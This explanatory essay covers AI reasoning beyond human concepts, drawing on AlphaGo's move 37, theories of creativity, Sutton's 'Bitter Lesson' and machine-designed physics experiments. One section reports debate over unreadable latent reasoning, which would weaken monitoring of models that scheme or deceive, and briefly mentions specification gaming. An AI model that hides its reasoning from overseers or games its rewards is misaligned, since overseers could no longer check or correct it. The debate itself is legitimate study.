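# Should AI Systems Reason Beyond Human Concepts? Discovery, Safety and Machine Creativity

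## What it would mean for a machine to think outside human concepts

AI systems sometimes reach good results using methods no person would have used, and some now do part of their reasoning in a form people cannot read. Researchers disagree about whether developers should allow this. The debate usually starts with a single move in a board game.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the grid than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, and won four. AlphaGo played black in the second game, on 10 March. Its move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone on the side nearer the centre. The move was on the fifth line from the edge, in a largely open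 area on the right, and AlphaGo left a group of its own stones lower down the board to play there.

One of the English-language commentators said he had thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake. The stone had no visible connection with the play before it, and Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, the European champion, as saying that the move goes against all conventional teaching. Lee left the room, came back, and spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and had advised DeepMind since, took only about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the 18 others.

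After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That figure comes from AlphaGo's calculations of how people play, and it measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game four, after which AlphaGo erred and lost.

Assessments of move 37 differ. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), calls it decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game in 2016, found the move rare and intriguing, but he called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a newer Go program, would make one other exchange first and then play the same move.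 This is some evidence that the move was at least sound, but it falls well short of showing that it won the game.

Move 37 convinced Lee Sedol that AlphaGo was creative, and Google DeepMind still displays his remark. Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar for real invention, which he says would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go. His distinction between finding a new move and inventing a new game is close to the one the philosopher Margaret Boden drew between exploring a set of rules and changing them.

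### How AlphaGo came to play it

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described AlphaGo's design six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol, and the version that played him used a similar design. It combines two training methods that most of today's language models also combine.

The first is imitation learning. DeepMind trained a neural network (in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights) on 30 million positions from games between people on an internet Go server. For each position, the network produced a probability for every legal move, and the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to make the human's actual move more probable. After training, the network's top choice matched the human's move in 57.0% of positions not used in training, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The procedure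 does not measure whether the human's move was good. Language models start out the same way, with training that raises the probability of whatever word the human author wrote next.

The second is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. DeepMind copied the imitation network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. The copy received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and no reward before the end of the game. Training then made every move it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss.

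The two rules look almost the same on paper. Write p(a|s) for the probability that the network gives to move a in position s. Then:

- imitation changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of log p(a|s), where a is the human's move;
- reinforcement changes them in proportion to the gradient of log p(a|s) × z, where a is the network's own move and z is the +1 or −1 at the end of the game.

The second rule makes no reference to human moves. The network trained with it beat the network that only imitated human players in more than 80% of their games. DeepMind then used the stronger network to generate another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and trained a "value network" on them to estimate which side would win from any position.

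During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a search. It simulated many continuations, and at each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached so far through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the probability the imitation network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already visited it. When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

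Suppose, for illustration, that the imitation network gives a conventional move 30% and an odd one 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The conventional move's bonus starts out 3,000 times as large, and it takes 2,999 visits to shrink to the size of the unvisited odd move's bonus. So the model of human play strongly influences where the search goes first. But once the odd move has had some visits, its bonus fades too, and the search then depends on Q. In the strongest published version, half of each evaluation came from the value network and half from a fast playout of the game to its end.

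Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasoned from this design that move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low P. She concluded that the high Q must have come from self-play, through the value network, since the fast playouts also used a policy trained on human moves. This is probably right, but it is an inference. Human-like playouts could also have favoured the move, because they score what follows a move, not the move itself.

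The 2016 version of AlphaGo still relied on human play. A network trained to imitate human moves guided every search it ran, and Silver and colleagues found that this network guided the search better than the stronger self-play network did. They guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. Fan Hui therefore went too far when he credited the move to decisions "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play".

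DeepMind removed the human games from training a year later. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random play with only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. For comparison, they also trained a network of the same architecture on human moves. That network was better at predicting what people would play, but it lost to the self-taught one.

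### Results, concepts and medium

People who call move 37 "alien" may mean the result, the concepts the system used internally to reach it, or the medium in which it reasoned. The result here is a move, but elsewhere it could be a proof, a molecule or a piece of code. The medium could be English sentences, formal symbols or the numbers inside a network. Any one of the three can be non-human while the other two are ordinary.

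Lee's move 78 was only a strange result. By Google's figure it was as improbable as move 37, but it came from a man who had learned Go from other people and thought about it as they do. Some of AlphaGo's own odd moves also have familiar ideas behind them, such as protecting a lead. Its move 167 in game two, the game of move 37, looked like a blunder to commentators. One of AlphaGo's creators explained that the program maximises its probability of winning, whatever the margin, so it will choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20.

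The medium of reasoning can also be strange even when the ideas are familiar. AlphaGo worked in layers of arithmetic and visit counts, never in words, for ordinary moves as well as for move 37. AlphaGo Zero also worked in numbers, yet it arrived at much of what human players know: standard corner sequences, the life and death of groups, influence, and territory. Silver and colleagues identified these concepts largely from the way the program played, which can show that a system behaves as if it had a concept but not that anything inside it matches ours. One hint of a difference was that AlphaGo Zero mastered "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later in its training, whereas beginners learn them among their first lessons.

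Go offers no clean example of strange concepts alone, but an imagined program can illustrate them. It predicts an eclipse for the same minute as every almanac and writes out its working in plain English, but the working defines and uses a quantity that no astronomer has ever thought of. The answer is ordinary and anyone can follow the text, yet the conceptual framework is new. A conceptual framework is the stock of concepts and rules of inference that a person or community uses to describe and solve problems.

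A patient astronomer could learn the new quantity, and then it would no longer be outside human concepts. Something like this happened in Go. Google DeepMind (2017) collected remarks from professionals about AlphaGo's influence, including Zhou Ruiyang's that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before. Whether there are concepts that people could never learn is a much harder question, and move 37 is poor evidence either way. The move shows that AlphaGo produced a strange result, but the medium it worked in was non-verbal by design, and the move alone is very little evidence about the concepts involved.

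### Reading the reasoning and checking the result

Unlike AlphaGo, current language models do much of their reasoning in words. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computing in a single step, too little for a hard problem. So it does the first part, writes down an intermediate result, and continues with that result as input. These notes, called the chain of thought, only partly record the model's internal processing, but people can read them, and OpenAI has reported catching misbehaviour in training by doing so. The alternative is latent reasoning, or "neuralese", in which the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numbers, where people cannot read them directly.

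A verifier is any procedure that checks a result without needing to know how the system found it. A proof checker, for instance, goes through a formal proof line by line and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. A test suite runs code and compares the output with the expected result, and a physical experiment can test a new material. The outcome of the check can also serve as the reward in training. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove formal mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

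In Go, the verifier is the final score, which shows who won but not whether a single move, such as AlphaGo's move 37, was good. At the time, only experts could judge a single move, and their first opinion was that move 37 was a mistake.

### What "allowed" can mean

In practice, deciding whether to allow machines to think in non-human ways involves at least three separate decisions, which different people may make.

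Developers choose an architecture that determines how much computing a model can do before it has to write something down. Hashim relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth stays within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Developers also choose what training rewards. DeepMind rewarded only winning when it trained AlphaGo by self-play. If it had also penalized moves that no professional would play, training would have discouraged moves like the 37th. Similarly, the developer of a language model can reward only correct answers, or can also reward working that a reader can follow.

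The last is which outputs people accept and act on. In Seoul, Aja Huang of DeepMind placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and he placed this one like the others. A civil engineer may refuse to build a bridge from a design she cannot understand, however the software arrived at it.

These choices can conflict. A company might insist on a readable chain of thought, reward only correct answers, and leave its customers to decide what to do with strange answers.

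### The opposing views

On the permissive side, Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, argues that forcing a system to process information as a human does caps it at the human level. He would judge systems by whether they achieve goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries. (The "misalignment" of his title means a lack of resemblance to human brains and human expectations, and has nothing to do with disobedience.)

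Many AI safety researchers hold that readable reasoning is one of the few ways to catch a model that schemes or deceives, and that developers should not give it up for better performance. When the report about Astra appeared, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. A related objection is that a system free to search for any solution may find ways of scoring well that its makers never wanted, which researchers call specification gaming.

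People who take a middle position would let a system search freely wherever a reliable verifier can check its results. Where there is no such verifier, they would ask for reasoning that people can follow, or limit how far the system may depart from what people already do.

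## What "out of the box" means for machine creativity

People who call an idea "out of the box" usually mean that it is both unexpected and good. Machines often produce ideas that have only one of these qualities.

Most psychologists define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. In a 2012 overview of this "standard definition", Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger call the two conditions originality and effectiveness. Novelty alone isn't enough because it is too easy to produce. A random string of two hundred letters is almost certainly new, and a computer can print millions of them. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that "there can be original nonsense" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity*, 2023), which is why, on the usual reading, he required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original.

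The value condition also has difficulties, because people call harmful things creative too, such as a new way of falsifying a company's accounts. The philosopher Berys Gaut requires only that a thing be good of its kind, so a fraud can be creative if it is good as a fraud. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would drop the value condition. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them, and they would still call it creative. Gaut's version is more useful for judging machines, because a program that searches for solutions needs some standard for deciding which to keep.

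Margaret Boden added a third condition: a creative idea is "new, surprising, and valuable". In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) also proposed three criteria, taken from patent law, which typically requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. But in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Wiggins (2006) points out that surprise is the audience's reaction, not a property of the system that made the thing. For example, a commentator took move 37 for a mistake, while Fan Hui soon saw its point.

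Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for "psychological") from ideas that are new in all of history (H-creative). Newton's calculus was P-creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton had not copied it. The standard corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero worked out on its own were new only to the program. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because its training text may well contain an idea it produces, and an outsider can seldom tell whether the model worked the idea out or repeated it.

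### Boden's three types

Boden sorts creative ideas by how their makers arrive at them. Her central term is the conceptual space, the set of things a domain's rules allow, such as grammatical English sentences or legal and sensible moves in Go.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) gave language models pairs of unrelated things and asked them to invent something from an analogy between the two. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was given a blue whale and a mattress. It matched the dust mites in a mattress's cover with the barnacles on a whale's skin. Vacuum cleaners remove mites from mattresses, but whales have nothing equivalent, so the model invented a "whale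 groomer drone" that clears off barnacles.

Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an existing space. When Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", he used a freedom English grammar already allowed, to put that many adjectives before a noun. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives a recent example from theoretical physics, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified a set of expressions, spotted the pattern behind them and proposed a new general formula. The paper classes this as closer to extrapolation from known cases than to a change in the rules.

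Transformational creativity changes the rules of a space, so that things it had excluded become possible. August Kekulé arrived at the ring structure of benzene by giving up the assumption that a molecule must form an open chain. Machine examples are scarce and doubtful. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) offers a possible example, though a much smaller change than Kekulé's. It describes a program that rewrites the assumptions behind a question before answering it. Asked why shoppers return so many online holiday purchases, the program dropped the assumption that the goods were at fault and looked at how people shop. Its answer was that people hurrying to buy a gift ignore return windows and whether the recipient will want it.

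### Wiggins's formal version

Boden's description blurs the rules that define a space with the rules that help somebody find things in it. Wiggins separates them. His framework has four main parts:

- U, the universe, contains every possible item, finished or unfinished.
- R is the set of rules by which a community decides which items count as the kind of thing in question. Applying R to U gives the conceptual space, C = R(U).
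- T is the strategy that a particular maker uses to get from one item to the next.
- E is the set of rules for judging how good an item is.

R has to be separate from E because a poem can be a proper sonnet and still be a bad one. It also has to be separate from T, since two makers can follow the same rules with different techniques. An expert organist can harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach at first sight, while a beginner struggles to do it at all, although the rules of Bach's harmony are the same for both.

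The process starts from an empty item. The maker applies T to get some new items, applies T again to those, and so on. Write reach(T) for everything this would produce if it went on for ever. T can take R and E into account, but nothing guarantees that it stays inside R. The items it reaches outside the accepted space form the set

B = reach(T) \ C,

where the backslash means "leaving out the members of". Wiggins calls this aberration. He chose the unfriendly word on purpose, because the art world often greets changes to an accepted style with hostility. Applying E to B then picks out V, the aberrant items that are good. When V contains everything in B, the aberration is perfect. It is productive when V contains some of B but not all of it, and pointless when V is empty.

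A toy example has all these parts. U is the set of three-note tunes that use only do, re, mi, fa and sol, leaving out unfinished tunes, so it contains 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 tunes. The local tradition, R, requires a tune to begin and end on do, which leaves five: do-do-do, do-re-do, do-mi-do, do-fa-do and do-sol-do. One composer's habit, T, is to start on do and then move up or down the scale by one or two steps each time, so she can reach seven tunes. Two of them, do-re-do and do-mi-do, belong to the tradition. The other five are aberrant: do-re-mi, do-re-fa, do-mi-re, do-mi-fa and do-mi-sol.

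Whether those five are any good depends on E, which here means the taste of the listeners:

| What the listeners value | Aberrant tunes they like | Kind of aberration | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note twice in a row | All five | Perfect | Widen R to admit all five |
| A mi somewhere in the tune | Four (all except do-re-fa) | Productive | Widen R to admit the four, and change T so that it no longer produces do-re-fa |
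| A return to do at the end | None | Pointless | Leave R alone and change T |

Wiggins recommends these responses. The example also contains two tunes, do-fa-do and do-sol-do, that have always been acceptable in the tradition but that this composer never finds. She could reach them by allowing herself bigger leaps, without anyone else having to change anything. A change of T like this can impress observers, who will often be unable to tell it from a change of rules.

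### Two ways out of the box

In these terms, "out of the box" can mean either an item outside R or a change to R itself. In a tradition where every tune must end on do, do-mi-sol is an item outside R. If the community changes R by dropping that rule, the number of acceptable tunes goes from 5 to 25, and every composer has 20 new ones to explore. In Boden's account, Arnold Schoenberg did this on a much larger scale when he dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

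Producing an item outside R is much easier than changing R. A system can break a rule by accident or without representing it, and a random generator does so constantly. Changing R requires other people, because R is the set of rules a community agrees on. Wiggins adds that a maker must be in some sense aware of the rules to transform them. He would call a lucky result produced without that awareness serendipity.

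Boden's view that transformation generally matters more than exploration doesn't follow from the definitions. A change to R might add only one dull tune, while a search within the old R might find something that generations of composers had missed. Wiggins also shows that transformation is itself a kind of higher-level exploration, in which a strategy leads from one set of rules to the next. A new set is worth having if it allows at least one new item that is valuable under the original E.

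Whether move 37 was exploratory depends on what counts as R. If R is the rules of Go, the move was exploratory, because it was legal and only AlphaGo's T differed from a human player's. If R is the norms that Go teachers pass on, the move lay outside R, and the evidence that it was sound would make it a valued aberration. Boden's conceptual spaces include styles of thought as well as formal rules, which favours the second reading.

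Even then, professional players, not AlphaGo, changed the norms. Nothing in the program, not even its model of human play, represented those norms as rules it could revise. The fairest description is probably that AlphaGo explored the possibilities of Go while people transformed how it was played, influenced more by AlphaGo's games as a whole than by any single move.

### A program that searches over rules

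Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tried to make a language model do the transforming itself. Universe of Thoughts, their method, has one mode for each of Boden's types. The transformational mode divides the conditions of a problem P into H, the requirements that must hold whatever happens, and R, the assumptions that could be otherwise. A language model would normally go straight to a solution s, with probability p(s | P, H, R). The new procedure first generates a changed set of assumptions, R′, and then a solution that fits it:

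p(s | P, H, R) ⟹ p(R′ | P, H, R) × p(s | P, H, R′)

The arrow means "gives way to", and the product stands for two steps in sequence, not for an exact equation.

The model first lists the assumptions it finds in the problem, then proposes five changes, such as removing, relaxing or reversing an assumption. Three yes-or-no checks test whether each change keeps the original goal, leaves the problem as hard as before, and opens up a different region of solutions. The model searches for an answer only under changes that pass all three. Without the first two checks, it could replace the problem with an easier one and solve that instead.

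This is close to the higher-level search in Wiggins, but the model can only change assumptions it has listed. It may never list an assumption that everyone takes for granted, as chemists did with open chains.

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani first tested the method with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on three tasks of their own: minimising the average delay at a one-lane bridge without building anything, cutting a neighbourhood's peak electricity demand, and bringing separate social groups together. Ten PhD students judged the answers, and the creativity score is the mean of novelty and usefulness. The rule-changing mode scored 0.68 on the bridge task, against 0.65 for the best general-purpose reasoning method, and 0.62 against 0.56 on the electricity task. On the social task it scored 0.55, just behind the best at 0.56.

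These gaps are small for ten answers per method. Nobody simulated the traffic, so the scores reflect how good an idea sounded. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the same answers. Across methods and tasks, its novelty scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.22, which is weak enough to be due to chance.

A sample answer to the bridge task also gives reason for doubt. It treats drivers as players in a game, each trying to cross as fast as possible, and uses the Nash equilibrium as the schedule. In a Nash equilibrium, no driver can gain by being the only one to change their choice. This reframes the problem, but with a textbook idea, and the equilibrium does not necessarily minimise the average delay, because selfish choices can leave everybody waiting longer than a coordinated plan would.

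The method did worse on HypoArena, a benchmark in which models propose scientific hypotheses and another model compares them in pairs. Over 100 tasks with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the rule-changing mode came sixth of seven methods and won 17.3% of its comparisons. The exploratory mode, which leaves the rules alone, came first with 32.7%. The rule-changing mode did slightly better than a single plain prompt, which won 14.3%, but used 52.5 times as much text in a check on ten of the tasks. HypoArena rewards hypotheses that stay close to the supplied evidence, which puts the rule-changing mode at a disadvantage. Judges preferred the full version to the same pipeline without the rule change 54.2% of the time, so the rule change itself seems to help a little.

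Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani then examined the 12 largest failures in which the model had applied a rule change. The change was poor in five cases and reasonable in the other seven, but in those seven the model did not turn it into a competitive hypothesis. In a biology case about species richness, the model relaxed a rule but then returned to objections about incomplete fossils. When the researchers made it spell out one consequence of the relaxed rule, its answer rose from seventh place to an average rank of 2.5. At least some of the failures therefore came from not working out what a new rule implied. The best models of 2026 are far stronger than the two in these tests and may not fail in the same way.

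Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that agents built on current language models can achieve transformational creativity. They distinguish interpolation (looking between known examples) and extrapolation (looking beyond them) from what they call hyperpolation (looking outside the dimensions of the examples). Only hyperpolation would count as transformational. An agent that founded a new programming paradigm or derived a new non-Euclidean geometry would meet their standard, but they admit that they have no general test for less dramatic cases. A tester could train a system on examples in n dimensions and then examine it in n + 1, but someone would first have to think of the extra dimension, which itself takes transformational creativity.

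### Whether the maker has to mean it

Some philosophers would not call any of these systems creative, however good the results. Gaut gives the examples of a snowflake and a pattern of dunes, which can be new and beautiful but aren't creative because no agent made them. An agent's involvement isn't enough either. A snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a lovely pattern from above has not created anything, because she did not intend the pattern. The argument depends on "creative" being a term of praise and on people not praising accidents.

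Machines seem to fail this condition. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) observe that creative programs generally cannot explain why they create without referring to their designers' goals. Franceschelli and Musolesi find that today's agents lack an interest of their own in the task, learning that lasts beyond a single episode, and intention. In their view, such an agent may do something creative without being creative itself.

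The usual reply is that this is a dispute about credit. GPT-5.2's formula is correct or incorrect whatever the model intended, and a drug would cure people just as well if a program had found it by blind search. Franceschelli and Musolesi agree for what they call functionalist creativity, which depends only on the product and which they attribute to nature as well as to AI agents. Theorists also don't all accept the intention condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many don't mention it, and that in 2018 Boden herself was willing to call natural processes such as evolution creative.

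Gaut also holds that nobody can act creatively by following an exact plan, such as an algorithm, that fixes the outcome and the route to it in advance. This condition is less damaging to machine creativity than it sounds, because people can run a fixed procedure without knowing where it will lead. AlphaGo ran an algorithm, but nobody at DeepMind could have predicted move 37 from the code beforehand.

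The reply about credit seems right for results that people can test independently of their maker, but weaker for results they can't. If a doctor proposes an odd treatment, colleagues will ask what she was trying to do and why she expects it to work, and her answers help them judge the treatment before any trial has finished. A maker that understood its own result could also say where the result would stop holding. A machine that lacks such understanding gives its users less help in judging its results, whether or not it deserves credit for them.

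## The case for letting machines reason in their own terms

The argument for letting machines reason in their own terms comes largely from two short essays. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that methods built on human knowledge keep losing to methods built on computing power. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he published in April 2025 with David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions and will probably come to think in ways unlike ours.

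Neither essay sets out a formal argument, but together with Cheung's post on "beneficial misalignment" they suggest this one:

1. Human concepts and human language reflect the limits of human minds, so they are unlikely to be the best possible tools for thinking.
2. A system that learns to match human reasoning inherits those limits.
3. Systems that search for themselves and learn from results have gone further than systems built on human knowledge, where people have tried both.
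4. So a developer who holds a system to human-like reasoning gives up discoveries it could have made.

Silver and Sutton provide most of the support for points 1 and 2. Sutton's earlier essay provides the history behind point 3, and Cheung states the conclusion most openly.

### Human language as a tool for thinking

Silver and Sutton point out that a language model that can write notes and read them back is in principle a universal computer, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. But they think it "highly unlikely that human language provides the optimal instance of a universal computer". A more efficient system might reason in formal symbols, or in lists of numbers that can take any value, unlike words, which must come from a fixed vocabulary.

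This is plausible, since people developed English for talking to each other, and mathematicians long ago switched to algebra for much of their work. However, if a model that writes English is already a universal computer, then using English slows the model down on some problems but doesn't limit what it can eventually work out. The slowdown could still matter a great deal, since a proof that takes a thousand years to write is useless, but someone has to measure how large it is.

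Cheung goes further. Beyond the human level, he would align only a system's outcomes and leave its internal representations free. He pictures human intelligence as a single point or a small region in a "space of capabilities." He criticizes NeuroAI, a field that often measures progress by how closely the activity inside an artificial network matches the activity in a brain. He accepts this measure up to the human level, because a robot that walks like a person is probably walking well, and for researchers trying to understand the brain.

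Cheung's claim that human-like processing caps a system at the human level doesn't follow. A program that reasoned exactly as a good chemist does, but ten thousand times faster and without forgetting anything it had read, would presumably make discoveries no chemist has made. The claim would hold only if there were discoveries that human-style reasoning could not reach at any speed. Cheung suggests that an AI might perceive high-dimensional physics that our brains evolved to ignore, but he gives no case of it. His example is move 37, but Fan Hui understood that move in about ten seconds.

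### What a system inherits from its teachers

Silver and Sutton use a thought experiment to show how AI systems can inherit the limits of human thought. If developers had trained an agent on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, it might have reasoned about a physics problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. The experts who marked each agent's answers would have shared its assumptions, so training would not have corrected them.

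They blame the way developers set rewards. In what they call human prejudgement, an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has tried it. For example, doctors might rate treatment A at 8 out of 10 and treatment B at 3, even though A cures 40% of patients and B cures 70%. A system that learns from the cures will find B, but one that learns from the ratings will propose A, and further training will only make it do so more reliably.

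Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward grounded, because it measures what an action did. A grounded reward can still come from a person. In one of their examples, somebody eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty, which they think teaches an assistant more than an expert's opinion of the recipe would. So they object to people judging an action before its effects are known, not to human involvement as such.

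For a system that only imitates people or only tries to please expert raters, this seems right. But the history in the thought experiment counts against a broader reading. The people who moved physics on from spirits to Newton grew up with the ideas of their time and argued about them in ordinary human languages, plus some mathematics. Silver and Sutton themselves credit the progress to making hypotheses, running experiments and revising the principles. This is a good argument for giving AI systems contact with the world. It is much weaker as an argument for letting them reason in a form people can't read. (Engineers also still design bridges with Newtonian mechanics, so not everything a system inherits is a fallacy.)

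### Sutton's history

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to entrants using statistical methods, which relied less on such knowledge and more on computation. In computer vision, deep learning replaced the detectors for edges and similar features that researchers had spent years designing by hand.

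Sutton finds the same sequence each time. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Their progress then levels off, and eventually an approach that relies on search and learning overtakes theirs. This happens because computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A program that applies a fixed list of expert rules gains little from a computer a thousand times as fast, while a search program can search roughly a thousand times as many positions. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge makes a method more complicated and harder to scale up.

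None of this shows that learning from people is a mistake. Speech recognisers learn from recordings of people talking, and the networks that took over computer vision learned largely from photographs that people had labelled. Their designers discarded human theories of speech and vision but kept the human examples. On this reading, a language model that learns grammar from text, without built-in rules, is a success for Sutton's lesson. Even Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, used an opening library its makers had prepared with grandmasters' help.

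AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned both chess and Go by playing against itself, without human examples. Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies in both games.

### What AlphaGo Zero shows

AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for the argument, because DeepMind also trained comparison programs on human games. Its single network takes a position and produces p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a forecast of the result. Before each move the program runs a search with the network's help. The search yields a second set of probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move, and these are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead. The game ends with a result z, which is +1 or −1 as before. Training then changes the weights to reduce

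(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves a, and a further small term stops the weights from growing too large. The squared part is the error in the forecast. The other part is smallest when p matches π. This is the imitation rule from the original AlphaGo with a different teacher: the network now imitates its own search instead of a person. A better network improves the search, and the improved search gives the network better moves to imitate. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself this way.

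Better engineering probably accounts for a good part of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The older program used separate networks to choose moves and to evaluate positions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues estimated that merging them added around 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and that a newer type of network added over 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead should score about 97%.

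A fairer comparison is with a network of the same architecture that DeepMind trained on human moves. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. This shows that self-play works better than imitation alone, but leaves open whether human games do lasting harm to a program that later learns by other means.

A third program, AlphaGo Master, began with human games and some hand-designed features, then trained by self-play with much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero later beat it by 89 games to 11, after 40 days of training with a larger network than in the three-day run. Starting from human play may have weakened Master, but it didn't hold Master at the human level.

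The theorem prover AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example outside games, has a similar history. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, but it still writes its proofs in a formal language that people designed and can read.

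In the abstract of his talk *The Era of Experience*, Silver adds DiscoRL, a system that discovered reinforcement learning algorithms he calls better than any that humans have designed. DiscoRL searched over ways of learning, whereas AlphaGo Zero searched over moves in a game. As with AlphaProof, the description comes from someone with a stake in the approach.

### Experiments no physicist had thought of

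In physics, people have sometimes had to work out afterwards why a machine's design succeeded. The physicist Mario Krenn writes programs that search for new experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that these programs have found set-ups no human physicist could find, including ways to produce complex quantum entanglement (correlations between particles that classical physics can't explain) and designs for extremely sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories have built many of the experiments. The detector designs, which Krenn developed with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, so far exist only in simulation, so nobody yet knows how well they would work as real instruments.

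Engineers at Princeton and IIT Madras have applied a related approach to the metal structures in wireless chips. A neural network predicts how a pattern of metal will respond to radio signals, and a search procedure looks for a pattern with the required response. Many of the resulting patterns look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, has said that humans cannot really understand them, and that human designers still have to correct the software's mistakes.

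Krenn and Champion say it usually takes weeks to understand the physics behind a computer-designed experiment. They also argue that when a machine answers a question humans can't, its solution must contain new ideas that humans can learn. "Must" seems too strong, because a design could work through a lucky combination of settings with no general idea behind it. But their claim was true of a new way of generating entangled photons that the programs found in 2017.

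The next project by Krenn's group complicates the conclusion that human-like constraints lead to fewer discoveries. The group wanted to understand its results sooner, and it took a definition of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. The group built an algorithm, Theseus, which represents an optics experiment as an abstract graph and removes everything the solution doesn't need. When Theseus solved a problem about entangling qubits, which are quantum systems with two states, the researchers saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to systems with more states. They introduced Theseus in 2021 and still use it for most of their work in quantum optics.

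Requiring an answer that people could read therefore led to a further result. This shows that "human-like" constraints can apply to either the search or the answer, and that some of them have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks. It doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, since Theseus could search in any way and only the form of its answer had to suit people.

### Aims for science that are not specific to humans

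Krenn and Champion also call for "nonanthropocentric" aims in science, but their position is rather different from Cheung's. They want definitions of understanding, curiosity, surprise and the like that apply equally to human and artificial scientists, in a form a computer can calculate. They would start by studying how the best human scientists work. They also want to keep understanding as a goal of science. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment and every chemical reaction, and say that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

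Researchers have already built a simple version of curiosity into AI agents. An agent playing a computer game gets a reward for taking actions whose consequences it can't yet predict well. Agents trained this way, without the game's score, can play many games.

Surprise has two standard definitions. Shannon's surprisal measures how improbable an observation d was, as −log P(d). Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation changes an observer's beliefs about the possible hypotheses h:

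Σ P(h|d) log [ P(h|d) / P(h) ].

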